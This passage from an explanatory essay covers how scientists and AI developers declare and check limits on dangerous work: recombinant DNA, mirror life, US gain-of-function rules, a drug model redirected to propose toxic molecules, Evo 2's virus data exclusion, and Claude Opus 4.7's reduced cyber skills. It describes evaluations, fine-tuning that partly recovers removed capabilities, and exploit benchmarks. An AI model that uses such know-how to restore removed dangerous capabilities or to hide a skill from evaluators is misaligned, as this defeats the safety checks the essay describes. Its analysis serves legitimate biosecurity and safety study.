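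Apple's 2021 promise doesn't cover this demand, because the state wants a search only for abuse images. But a scanner built under a court order would renew concerns about what else might be added to its list, and Apple could no longer respond by cancelling the system.

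## Biologists and chemists who published the experiments they would not do

Apple gave up its scanner only after publishing a detailed design, and anyone who wants one built can now point to that design. Scientists face a similar problem in dual-use research, which is meant to do good but could also help someone do serious harm. To ask colleagues to avoid a dangerous experiment, they have to describe it, and the description may reach someone who wants to carry it out. Groups of biologists and chemists still published such limits in 1974, 2022 and 2024.

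### The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA

In June 1971, while teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Pollack feared that this might give people cancer. He and Joseph Sambrook drafted a warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it, as Pollack and Cobb recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022).

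Three years later Berg led a public letter himself. Biologists had by then learned to join genetic material from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. The letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974, and also in *Nature* and *PNAS*. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the signatories asked scientists to defer two types of experiment and to think hard about a third:

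- **Defer:** giving a species of bacteria a type of drug resistance that it doesn't already have.
- **Defer:** joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on.
- **Weigh with care:** joining other animal DNA to plasmids. This should "not be undertaken lightly", because the DNA of many animal cells has sequences in common with tumour viruses.

These were real non-goals because Berg's own laboratory had planned an experiment of this kind, and the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two pioneers of gene cloning. The scope was narrow enough that biologists could tell whether a planned experiment fell within it, and they could continue other work with recombinant DNA.

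*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes the deferral as a voluntary moratorium until an international conference could assess the risks. Unlike Google and Apple, Berg's group named the event that would prompt it to reconsider, and then organised that event. Only the opinion of other scientists enforced the deferral, and outsiders could check published papers but not work in private laboratories.

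### From deferral to containment at Asilomar

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, about seven months after the letter, and brought together scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists. They had to judge risks that nobody had measured, and the obvious way to measure them was to do the experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, a participant, who asked how anyone could find out the truth "without taking a minimum of risk". Even studying the technique was risky, because any study needed live microbes, which can escape and multiply.

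For most work, the participants replaced the deferral with graded containment. They agreed that containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design and match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *CRISPR as agent* calls a set of four levels of physical containment the most significant outcome. The participants also recommended biological barriers, such as host bacteria that are less likely to survive outside a laboratory. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains that they expected the first risk estimates to be intuitive and later ones to improve with knowledge.

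Once containment replaced the deferral, a reviewer had to check whether the laboratory was secure enough for a certain experiment, rather than whether anyone was doing it. An inspector can check a laboratory's security by visiting.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines that still apply. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards and invites comments until 19 October. Pollack and Cobb say the debate led to measures that made the technology safe to use. It is hard to tell how much those measures achieved, because the deferred experiments may have been less dangerous than they looked.

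### The scientists who gave up mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists considered and rejected containment for a different hazard, mirror organisms. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

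Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and predators that limit bacterial populations, so a mirror bacterium might escape all of them. The group could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

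At Asilomar, scientists accepted weakened bacteria and secure buildings as protection. Adamala and colleagues consider both inadequate here, where a single failure might be irreversible. Accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, evolution or human error could defeat engineered safeguards, and other people could repeat the work without those safeguards.

The warning is more credible because some of its signatories were giving up their own ambitions. Katarzyna Adamala, the first author, had previously worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, and others had regarded mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. The US National Science Foundation had also funded such work, awarding two grants in 2019, worth nearly $4 million together, to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, the Congressional Research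 Service (2025) reports.

The signatories set out their reasons in a technical report of 299 pages, and drew the boundary in the article itself:

| Work | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a mirror organism, with or without containment | Do not permit or fund it | The harm could be irreversible, and the benefits are limited |
| Making a complete mirror genome, or a complete set of mirror proteins | Prevent it | Several difficult steps should remain between any builder and a living cell |
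| Making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine | No new restrictions | They can last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions |
| Building synthetic cells from ordinary molecules | Continue | Much of this work doesn't directly enable mirror bacteria, and it is valuable to basic science |
| Studying immune reactions to mirror molecules, and ways of detecting mirror bacteria | Consider it, in an open, international setting | It would help if prevention failed, and doesn't require a mirror organism |

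They also said the recommendation holds unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers. This condition raises Kourilsky's difficulty again, because the most direct evidence would come from building the organism. Experiments with individual mirror molecules could supply some evidence, but perhaps not enough to persuade anyone who fears the worst case.

### Objections about timing and breadth

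Some scientists think the warning is premature. In Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, calls the step from mirror molecules to a living organism an enormous leap. He says nobody knows whether such an organism would be viable or competitive outside a laboratory. Another contributor doesn't take the threat seriously at all, because no one has come close to making mirror life.

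*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the signatories agree the capability is probably at least a decade away, and that other experts estimate 10 to 30 years. The signatories see the delay as a reason to decide now, while few people have money or careers at stake. Adamala told Scientific American that she could list everything that has to happen before someone builds a mirror cell, and that none of those steps depends on a breakthrough that might never come.

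The timing objection is a fair answer to anyone who predicts disaster next year, but it doesn't give scientists a reason to build mirror life later. It does reveal a weakness in the evidence, because giving up something nobody can yet do is easy. McCann's criticism of rules about capabilities a system lacks applies here. No research group is known to be working towards a mirror organism today, but the reason could be restraint or difficulty, and the commitment won't really be tested until the work becomes feasible.

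The biology is also disputed. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news summary, reports that British scientific advisers thought a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but might also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Adamala and colleagues call their own analysis "necessarily uncertain". They base their case on the possible harm being so large that even a modest probability of it would be enough.

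One objection to banning mirror bacteria is that so broad a ban might stop useful medicine. Some of the scientists Cara mentions argue that well-managed research could still bring important advances. Adamala and colleagues answer that chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria, so little would be lost by banning the bacteria.

The boundary is harder to defend against research with other aims. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to address the issue, warned that such research might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create. A laboratory that makes one mirror protein after another for medical reasons gets closer to a complete set, though no single protein breaks the rule. A ban on the complete set is clear but takes effect late, while an earlier limit would catch more projects, both dangerous and harmless.

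### What official bodies did about mirror life

Several signatories argued in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint is not enough without lasting policy. The first official responses were mostly discussions. The US National Academies held a workshop at the Dialogues Fund's request and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which record what participants said and are not a consensus report. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life is growing. Ireland reports that the board warned further progress could lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try.

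*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, urges policymakers to start now on slow measures such as legislation and treaties. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary in The Straits Times, also calls for global rules, and for suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

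The US government went further in July 2026. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibits, in a footnote, federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which a federal agency had funded seven years earlier. Wain-Hobson's essay *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for a group that campaigns against risky virology, calls the footnote "excellent" and in line with what many of the signatories wanted.

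However, it is narrower than their recommendation. The footnote mentions organisms but not complete genomes or sets of proteins, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work.

### US rules since the May 2025 executive order

The footnote belongs to a larger policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, work that makes a biological agent more harmful, for instance by helping it spread. The policy was issued late. Universities had prepared for dual-use rules written in 2024 and due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The White House issued Executive Order 14292 the day before, giving officials 120 days to revise or replace those rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

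Meanwhile, NIH had to apply the order's definition. In a notice quoted by the University of Maine, it said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such projects. It also told everyone with an NIH award to review their current work.

The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

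Even then the suspension didn't end. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects remain paused until the agency has established its own requirements. Counting from 20 July, agencies have until 18 October to set up an independent review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. The 1974 deferral ended on time because the people who called for it also organised the conference, whereas researchers affected by the 2025 suspension have had to wait for officials who missed their first deadline.

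SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the wording is so vague that it could complicate the rules. Wain-Hobson, however, defends the open-ended categories, arguing that no list can anticipate everything biologists might do.

### How institutional reviewers use a protocol's stated limits

Under the new policy, a project's fate depends on which of these categories it falls into:

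- **Dangerous gain-of-function research** seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed outcomes, and could do serious harm to society. It can't receive federal money.
- **Potential gain-of-function research** could produce such an outcome. It can receive money if the independent body finds that it doesn't meet the first definition.

The lead researcher must decide whether a proposal falls into either category and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, the researcher and a committee at their institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a risk mitigation plan. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The plan is in effect a documented non-goal, because it must include changes to the experiment that ensure no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place.

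Suppose a university team studies why a bacterium that rots stored potatoes survives the cold. A hardier strain could be one of the seven outcomes, so the team writes in its protocol that it will switch genes off but never add any, and that it will destroy any culture that outlives the original strain.

The committee would first ask whether this limit rules out the dangerous result. Switching off a gene can occasionally make a bacterium hardier, so the first promise isn't enough without the second. The committee would then ask who measures survival, how soon anyone would notice a hardier strain, and whether a safer experiment could answer the team's question.

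Once the project receives money, the plan becomes a condition of the funding. The committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan, and the funding agency must approve any changes to it. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

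This is stricter than a non-goal in Ubl's sense, because the definition covers what the team seeks and also what an experiment achieves, whatever the team intended.

The first step is the weak point, because researchers classify their own work. The independent body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative statements each year. If a dishonest researcher filed four false statements and each had a 25% chance of being audited, the auditors would examine at least one about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), but they would still have to recognise that it was false.

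Honest researchers may also disagree about which projects count. A project has "potential" if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but the policy doesn't specify how likely that is. The definition of a risk mitigation plan is also confusing, because researchers must write one for potential gain-of-function research, yet the definition excludes plans for allowing such research. The agencies' guidance will have to resolve these ambiguities before committees can apply the rules consistently.

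### The toxic molecules that nobody made

The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, and it covers only biological agents and toxins derived from them. It therefore wouldn't cover a 2022 demonstration in which a drug-discovery team's AI model proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, reports that the team never synthesised the molecules and nobody tested them. The team withheld the operational details and presented the paper as a warning. These limits made the work safer but restricted what it could prove. The review notes that the paper showed that someone could easily redirect a model built for medicine, not that the particular molecules were poisonous.

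Readers can confirm that the paper leaves out the method, but they have to take the team's word that nobody made the molecules. The paper could not prevent someone else from going further.

The objection to the team's decision is that publishing showed malicious readers that the approach works and how little time it takes. If the method is simple, a competent reader might reconstruct it, so withholding the details would achieve little. The argument for publishing is that other companies were using similar models without thinking about misuse, and a general warning would have been easier to ignore than a number.

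The case for publishing seems slightly stronger than the case against it. The risk existed wherever such models existed, and developers couldn't guard against it until they knew about it. But the team could perhaps have made its point with a less striking result, or shown the full result only to regulators and other developers. AI developers can also act earlier by limiting what a model learns, as Evo 2's developers did when they left viruses that infect humans out of the genome model's training data.

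### The danger of advertising a hazard

Any published list of experiments that experts consider too dangerous could serve as a list of suggestions. The US government recognises this problem in its definition of serious harm to society, which includes an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge itself.

How much a statement helps a malicious reader depends on what that reader lacks. The idea of mirror life was already public, since scientists had published warnings about it in 1992 and the 2019 grants were public. The remaining obstacle is years of difficult laboratory work, which a warning does not shorten. The people most likely to create a mirror organism were well-meaning researchers with public money, and an article in *Science* was a good way to reach them. With the toxic molecules, the work was quick and the idea was less familiar, so the announcement itself revealed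 more.

One remedy is to describe only the category. The potato researchers could publish this sentence:

> We will not make the bacterium better able to survive outside the laboratory.

Their protocol would also identify the genes most likely to have that effect, so the committee could check that nobody altered them. The public doesn't need the list of genes to understand the commitment, and publishing it would save a malicious reader some work.

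But a vaguer statement is harder to check. The US policy deals with this by giving some readers more detail than others. Committee members see the full plan and may have to sign non-disclosure agreements, while the independent body publishes an annual report that omits sensitive information. The public has to trust the committee, as it had to trust Google's, though the independent body and the funding agency can examine the committee's work.

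A group can also choose which open questions to publicise. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2026) lists only those gaps in knowledge about mirror life that researchers could fill without making mirror life easier to create.

Adamala and colleagues took a greater risk by publishing a 299-page analysis of feasibility as well as danger. They had asked an entire field to give up a goal, and sceptics could hardly test the argument without seeing it. Publishing the analysis is defensible because the hazard would take a long time to create, but it would be a poor model for a hazard that someone could create next month.

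Saying nothing is also risky, because other scientists may start the same experiment without knowing why an earlier group declined it. But when a danger is both new and easy to create, even describing its general category can reveal too much, because the category itself is the discovery. In that case, a team should probably tell a regulator or funder in confidence and leave the non-goal out of its public documents.

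## Evo 2: a genome model trained without viruses that infect humans

The makers of Evo 2, an AI model that reads and writes DNA, tried to keep it from learning a dangerous capability by leaving the related class of material out of its training data, a method called data exclusion. The drug-discovery team whose model proposed 40,000 toxic molecules could only withhold details afterwards, because the model could already generate them.

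The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed Evo 2 with the chip maker NVIDIA and scientists at Stanford and other universities. It released the model with a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026.

### How a genome language model works

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A genome language model is trained on this chain as text. It predicts the next letter in a real genome, and the training software adjusts it to make the correct letter more probable. After trillions of letters, its predictions reflect patterns such as where genes begin and which stretches of DNA rarely vary.

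Researchers can then use the model to score a sequence by comparing the probability it gives a normal gene with the probability it gives a mutated copy. If the mutation makes the sequence much less probable, evolution has often weeded out similar changes, so the mutation may be harmful. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that this works well for many mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

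A model of this kind can also write DNA. A researcher supplies an opening stretch, and the model continues it letter by letter. Some models accept instructions as well. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* gives the example of a researcher who specifies a species and a level of gene activity and receives a sequence designed to match.

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it processed 9.3 trillion DNA letters in training. The core of its training data was 128,411 genomes, of which 113,379 came from bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms without a nucleus) and 15,032 from eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). The whole dataset contains about 8.8 trillion letters, so the model must have processed some of it more than once.

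### What the developers left out, and why

Arc excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. It kept bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

Summaries sometimes make the exclusion sound narrower than it was. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* mentions only viruses that infect humans, but Arc also left out viruses of pigs, wheat and mushrooms. The exclusion was also broader than the developers' stated aim, which was to avoid spreading the ability "to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". They presumably excluded more because viruses can jump between species, and a model trained on the close relatives of a human virus could learn a good deal about the human one. A broad rule is also easier to apply, since a curator needs to know only what kind of host a virus infects.

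Modeling viruses that infect humans was a real non-goal, because many of their genomes are public and a model meant to cover all domains of life would naturally include them.

Brixi and colleagues say they excluded these viruses because they chose to release everything openly. An open model lets other scientists examine and build on the work, but people may also use it in ways that the developers didn't anticipate. Outside experts had raised this concern after the release of Evo 1, the previous model, even though its developers had excluded the same viruses. The Evo 2 team says it worked with these experts on the data exclusion and on tests of the finished model. It also cites commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design, published in March 2024.

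Three of the four people who carried out the safety investigation (Madelena Ng, Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard) had co-written the *Science* article that the team cites for the experts' concerns, so they knew what to look for. But all four also co-wrote the Evo 2 preprint, so their tests were not independent.

### How the developers checked that the capability was missing

Leaving data out of training doesn't guarantee that a model will lack the related capability. Viruses rely on the machinery of the cells they infect, and the team trained Evo 2 on the genomes of many of their hosts, including humans. Some of what it learned from those genomes might therefore have applied to the excluded viruses, so the team ran three tests to check.

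The first measured perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about each letter. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* correct letters, then

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A model that always gave the correct letter a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, the same as choosing between two equally likely letters. Guessing blindly among four letters gives 4. The team tested Evo 2 on random 512-letter stretches from viruses on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Its perplexity was consistently higher on these than on phages, which were in its training data, or on viruses that don't cause disease.

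The second test used deep mutational scans, in which biologists make many variants of one protein and measure how well each works. The team compared those measurements with Evo 2's scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the variants in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one. Across 18 scans of proteins from viruses that infect humans, including influenza, HIV and Zika, the team found no correlation. On nine sets of scans of bacterial proteins and six of human proteins, Evo 2 performed about as well as leading models built specially for proteins.

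In the third test, the team tried to draw out the missing knowledge directly. They gave Evo 2 part of a viral protein's sequence and counted how many of the remaining amino acids it reproduced correctly. The results were about the same as for random sequences. In a similar test, the model completed genes from six species, ranging from a microbe to humans, with high accuracy.

The comparisons make these results convincing. Evo 2 did badly on the excluded viruses but well on much of what it had trained on, whereas a weak model would have done badly on everything. It could even help predict which genes are essential to a phage.

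The third test has a limitation, though. A 2025 commentary, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, criticises many evaluations of Evo 2's writing ability for resembling tests of recall, in which the model gets credit for reproducing something close to its training data. Testing recall is a sensible way to check whether a model has learned a certain class of virus. But a model that can't reproduce known proteins might still write an unfamiliar sequence that works, and only laboratory experiments, which few people would want anyone to run on human viruses, could show whether it had.

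### What an outsider can verify

Arc published Evo 2's training data, its training code and the model itself, so outsiders can check whether viruses that infect humans were excluded without asking permission. A virologist can search the dataset for a particular virus, and anyone who suspects that the team chose easy examples can repeat the tests with others. Google's staff and critics, by contrast, could not see the projects that its committees approved, and Apple asked its customers to trust rules that it could change.

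This is much stronger evidence than a promise. A developer who had secretly included the viruses would have taken a big risk by publishing the dataset and the model, because a single sceptic with enough computing power could have exposed the lie. By the time of the *Nature* publication, people had downloaded the dataset more than 48,000 times and the models more than 100,000 times from one site alone, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

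The dataset and the test results also strengthen each other as evidence. The dataset alone can't prove that Arc trained the model on exactly those files, but if Arc had added a large collection of human viruses, the model would probably have done better than chance on the tests.

It would be useful to know how thoroughly the team checked for viruses in the part of the training data that came from 41,253 metagenomes and genomes assembled from them. A metagenome is the mixed DNA of everything in a sample of, for example, seawater or an animal's gut, and it can include DNA from viruses. Brixi and colleagues state that they removed viruses of eukaryotes from the training data as a whole, but their description of how they filtered the metagenomic data by length, gene content and duplication doesn't mention a filter for viruses. The test results suggest that if any remained, there were too few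 to teach the model much.

Because Evo 2 was released openly, Arc also can't add the excluded viruses to the copies people already have, whereas Google could delete its list of excluded applications. The developers could decide differently for a successor model, but they haven't said what evidence would lead them to include the viruses.

### Missing data and missing capability

Brixi and colleagues warned from the start that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* later found that people could partly recover the excluded capability in the openly released model. Pannu and Hernandez-Boussard, who co-wrote it, had also carried out Evo 2's safety investigation, so the finding comes partly from the developers' own team.

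This doesn't make the developers' statements false, but it limits what a reviewer can conclude from them. Three claims are easy to confuse:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arc did not train Evo 2 on the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | The published dataset and the description of how Arc built it | Well supported, apart from the question about mixed samples |
| Evo 2 as released does no better than chance on proteins from human viruses | The developers' tests, which others can repeat | Well supported for the viruses they tested |
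| Nobody can make Evo 2 do better | None | Contradicted by the later study |

A risk reviewer usually cares most about the third claim, because a person who wants to misuse a model may modify it. Excluding data from training does not establish that the model cannot be made to perform the related tasks, and a reviewer who assumes it does will underestimate the risk.

The difficulty comes from the same openness that made the exclusion easy to check. If Arc had offered Evo 2 only through its own website, it could have controlled what users did to the model, making the exclusion harder to undo. But outsiders would have had to trust Arc's account of what was in the data. A developer could reduce this conflict by keeping the model on its own servers and giving a few independent testers full access, though the public would have to trust the testers.

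The exclusion still removes the easiest route to misuse, because someone who downloads Evo 2 and asks it to complete a protein from a human virus gets noise. The recovery was also only partial, and making a working virus takes much more than a generated sequence. A reviewer could reasonably count the exclusion as an obstacle, provided that the assessment doesn't depend on it alone.

Arc has responded only in general terms. In its 2026 account, it repeated that Evo 2's output for disease-causing viral proteins was "effectively random" and said that biosafety would need further work as future models become more capable. The account didn't mention the partial recovery or propose a way to keep a data exclusion effective in a model that anyone can modify.

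### The viruses that infect bacteria

In 2025, researchers at Arc and Stanford used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete virus genomes. They chose relatives of ΦX174, a phage with only 11 genes that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. They tested 285 designs in the laboratory, and 16 of them multiplied and slowed the growth of their target bacteria. The working phages had no effect on unrelated strains.

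When the 2025 commentary on genomic language models appeared, nobody had synthesized any of the genomes Evo 2 generated and tested them in living cells. The phage study filled that gap, at least for a very small genome. It also made the limits on the work more important, because the models could now help create a working virus.

The researchers chose a target that infects bacteria and used models whose developers had excluded the viruses of eukaryotes from the training data. Arc Institute cites both limits in arguing that a phage designed this way would be highly unlikely to harm human cells. The choice of target seems to be the stronger reason. Phages infect only bacteria, so a design based on one would probably have been safe for human cells even if the model had trained on every known virus. The data exclusion adds some protection if a design changes in an unexpected way, but it matters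 more for what other people might try with the same model.

Commentators have generally accepted the limits but doubt that they will be enough in future. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, written by engineers who work in vaccine manufacturing and public health security, mentions both limits and sees good reasons to continue the research, since phages might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. It warns, however, that the ability to design biological systems may improve faster than the safeguards. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, warns that more capable successors to Evo 2 could help someone develop new or enhanced pathogens and evade existing safeguards.

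Neither of these is really a criticism of the phage researchers. Their choice of target was a non-goal in the same sense as the potato team's promise never to add genes, and it limited only their own experiment. Other laboratories could learn from the published result that the approach works. The benefit to medicine seems a good enough reason to have published, especially as the team had picked a target that was useful in its own right. But "we only designed phages" describes one study and should not be treated as a property of the models.

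### The cost to virus research

The developers counted Evo 2's failure on human viruses as a success, though it makes the model useless to virologists who study them.

Scoring mutations is one of the things Evo 2 does best, but its scores for influenza mutations are no better than a random ordering. A public health laboratory therefore couldn't use them to tell whether a new mutation in this winter's influenza makes the virus fitter. The 18 scans that the team used also included a protein from SARS-CoV-2 that drug developers target, and the outer shell of AAV2, a virus that gene therapists use to carry healthy genes into patients' cells. The exclusion covers AAV2 because it infects humans, even though people trying to improve its shell have no interest in causing disease.

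The broad exclusion also affects people who don't study human disease. A plant scientist who wants tomatoes to resist a virus could use Evo 2 to study the tomato's genes, but would get little help with the virus. A vet studying a viral infection in pigs would have the same problem. A narrower exclusion would have reduced this problem, but it would also have given the model more material that resembles human viruses.

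It is hard to say how much useful research the exclusion has prevented. Virologists have other tools, including models trained on viruses, so the loss is smaller than if Evo 2 were the only model available. Their availability also weakens the case for the exclusion, since a person with bad intentions might use those tools too. The main difference is that Evo 2 is very large, covers all domains of life and is free to download, which gave its developers good reason to be more careful with it than with a narrow research tool.

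The exclusion also burdens different people from those it protects. If it prevents a disaster, nobody will be able to identify the disaster that was prevented, while the laboratory with the influenza sample notices the gap immediately. Developers may therefore face steady pressure to restore the viruses to the training data, and they can cite a published reason in response.

### Proposals for controlled access

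Some biosecurity researchers want to restrict access to the most sensitive virus data instead of restricting the model. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a framework for doing this. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who also worked on Evo 2's safety tests, co-wrote the framework. Pannu is more concerned about specialised biological models than about general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

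The argument is that some developers, including Evo 2's, have chosen not to train on virus data, but other people can add the data to a released model as long as they remain on the open web. If the data were harder to get, a voluntary exclusion would be harder to reverse. Pannu told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access", but objects to making the data available to anonymous users.

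The influenza laboratory might apply through its institution, prove who its staff are and explain what they want to study. It could then download the restricted data, or use a secure server to run a model trained on them. An investigator could trace misuse through a record of who used what. This resembles the arrangement for dangerous biology experiments in the US, where a committee sees details withheld from the public.

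Controlled access would hinder research less than excluding the data from every model, because the people with the best reasons to study viruses could go on doing so. But nobody can recall data that people have already copied, so the restrictions would be most effective for sequences and measurements that scientists have yet to publish. Somebody would also have to decide which users are legitimate, and a small laboratory in a poor country might wait longer for approval than a famous university. Such a delay would matter in an outbreak; vaccine developers began work on covid-19 within days of scientists posting the virus's genome online in January 2020.

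These objections are good reasons to restrict only the data most useful for misuse and to leave ordinary genome sequences open, at least during an emergency. They are weaker reasons to change nothing. Without some control over the data, even if a developer honestly reports that its model never trained on dangerous viruses, a reviewer still has to ask what data the next user might add.

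## Claude Opus 4.7: reducing one capability in a general-purpose model

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Opus 4.7 is a general-purpose model that people use for programming, financial analysis and other office work. Evo 2, by contrast, handles only DNA, so its developers could leave out a whole class of viruses and keep most of what people wanted from the model.

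### What the announcement claimed

"Differentially" means that Anthropic wanted to weaken those skills more than the others. Making a model worse at everything would also make it worse at hacking, but Anthropic was selling Opus 4.7 as better at programming than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It therefore needed to hold back hacking while improving related skills.

The reason was a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept it from the public because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic planned to test new cyber safeguards, software that detects and blocks dangerous requests, on weaker models before releasing anything like Mythos widely. Opus 4.7 was the first of these models. The attempt to reduce the capability itself was mentioned only in a parenthetical remark.

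Anthropic did not say in the announcement which cyber skills it had tried to reduce, how it had tried to reduce them, or how much they declined. The method matters because removing texts about hacking from the training data could leave real gaps in a model's knowledge, while training it to do badly at hacking tasks might only hide a skill that someone could restore. Anthropic may have withheld the method so that nobody would try to reverse it, but that would not explain leaving out the size of the effect, which would be of little use to an attacker.

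"Experimented with efforts" is also a careful phrase, since an experiment can fail. Some of the press coverage presented the attempt as a result. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic "deliberately throttles cyber capabilities", and the headline of Bathgate's ITPro article, *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, describes the company as toning down the model's cyber uses.

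The sentence gives a reviewer almost no evidence of whether the experiment worked, because a developer would be about as likely to write it if the experiment had done nothing. It also doesn't quite state a non-goal, because Anthropic reported something it had tried rather than a decision about what the model would be.

### Scores beside Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

The model's test results might fill the gap. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, gives these figures from the Opus 4.7 system card, the document Anthropic published with the model to report its tests and risks:

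| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Cybench is a set of exercises from hacking competitions, and all three models score so close to the maximum that it hardly distinguishes them. In CyberGym, a model reads a short description of a known flaw in a real open-source program and has to reproduce the flaw. In the Firefox test, a model receives crashes from an old version of the browser with some protections removed, and has to turn one of them into a working attack. The model gets partial credit for an important intermediate step.

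Opus 4.7 scores about the same as Opus 4.6 on most of these tests, and the differences are too small to show a real change. The Firefox test has 250 trials, so 0.8% is two successes and 1.2% is three. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, chance could move a score of 73% by about two percentage points in either direction.

How Anthropic ran the tests seems to matter more than the gap between the two models. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym. The Opus 4.7 system card, published nine days after the Mythos Preview card, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 74%. A seven-point difference is too large to be chance, so something about the test had probably changed. The partial Firefox score is also uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, gives Opus 4.7 35.2% for partial and full exploits combined, less than the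 45.2% that thezvi reports for partial exploits alone.

### Why these scores can't isolate the training change

Even perfect measurements would not settle how much the reduction did, because Opus 4.7 differs from Opus 4.6 in many other ways. It sees images in more detail, follows instructions more literally and writes better code. The change in its cyber score combines the effect of all this with the effect of the reduction:

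observed change = gain from everything else − loss from the reduction

The CyberGym score fell by 1 point, but that doesn't show how much the capability reduction lowered it, because the effect of the other changes to the model is unknown. The reduction took away eleven points if those changes would have added ten, but one point, which is within the range of chance, if they would have added nothing.

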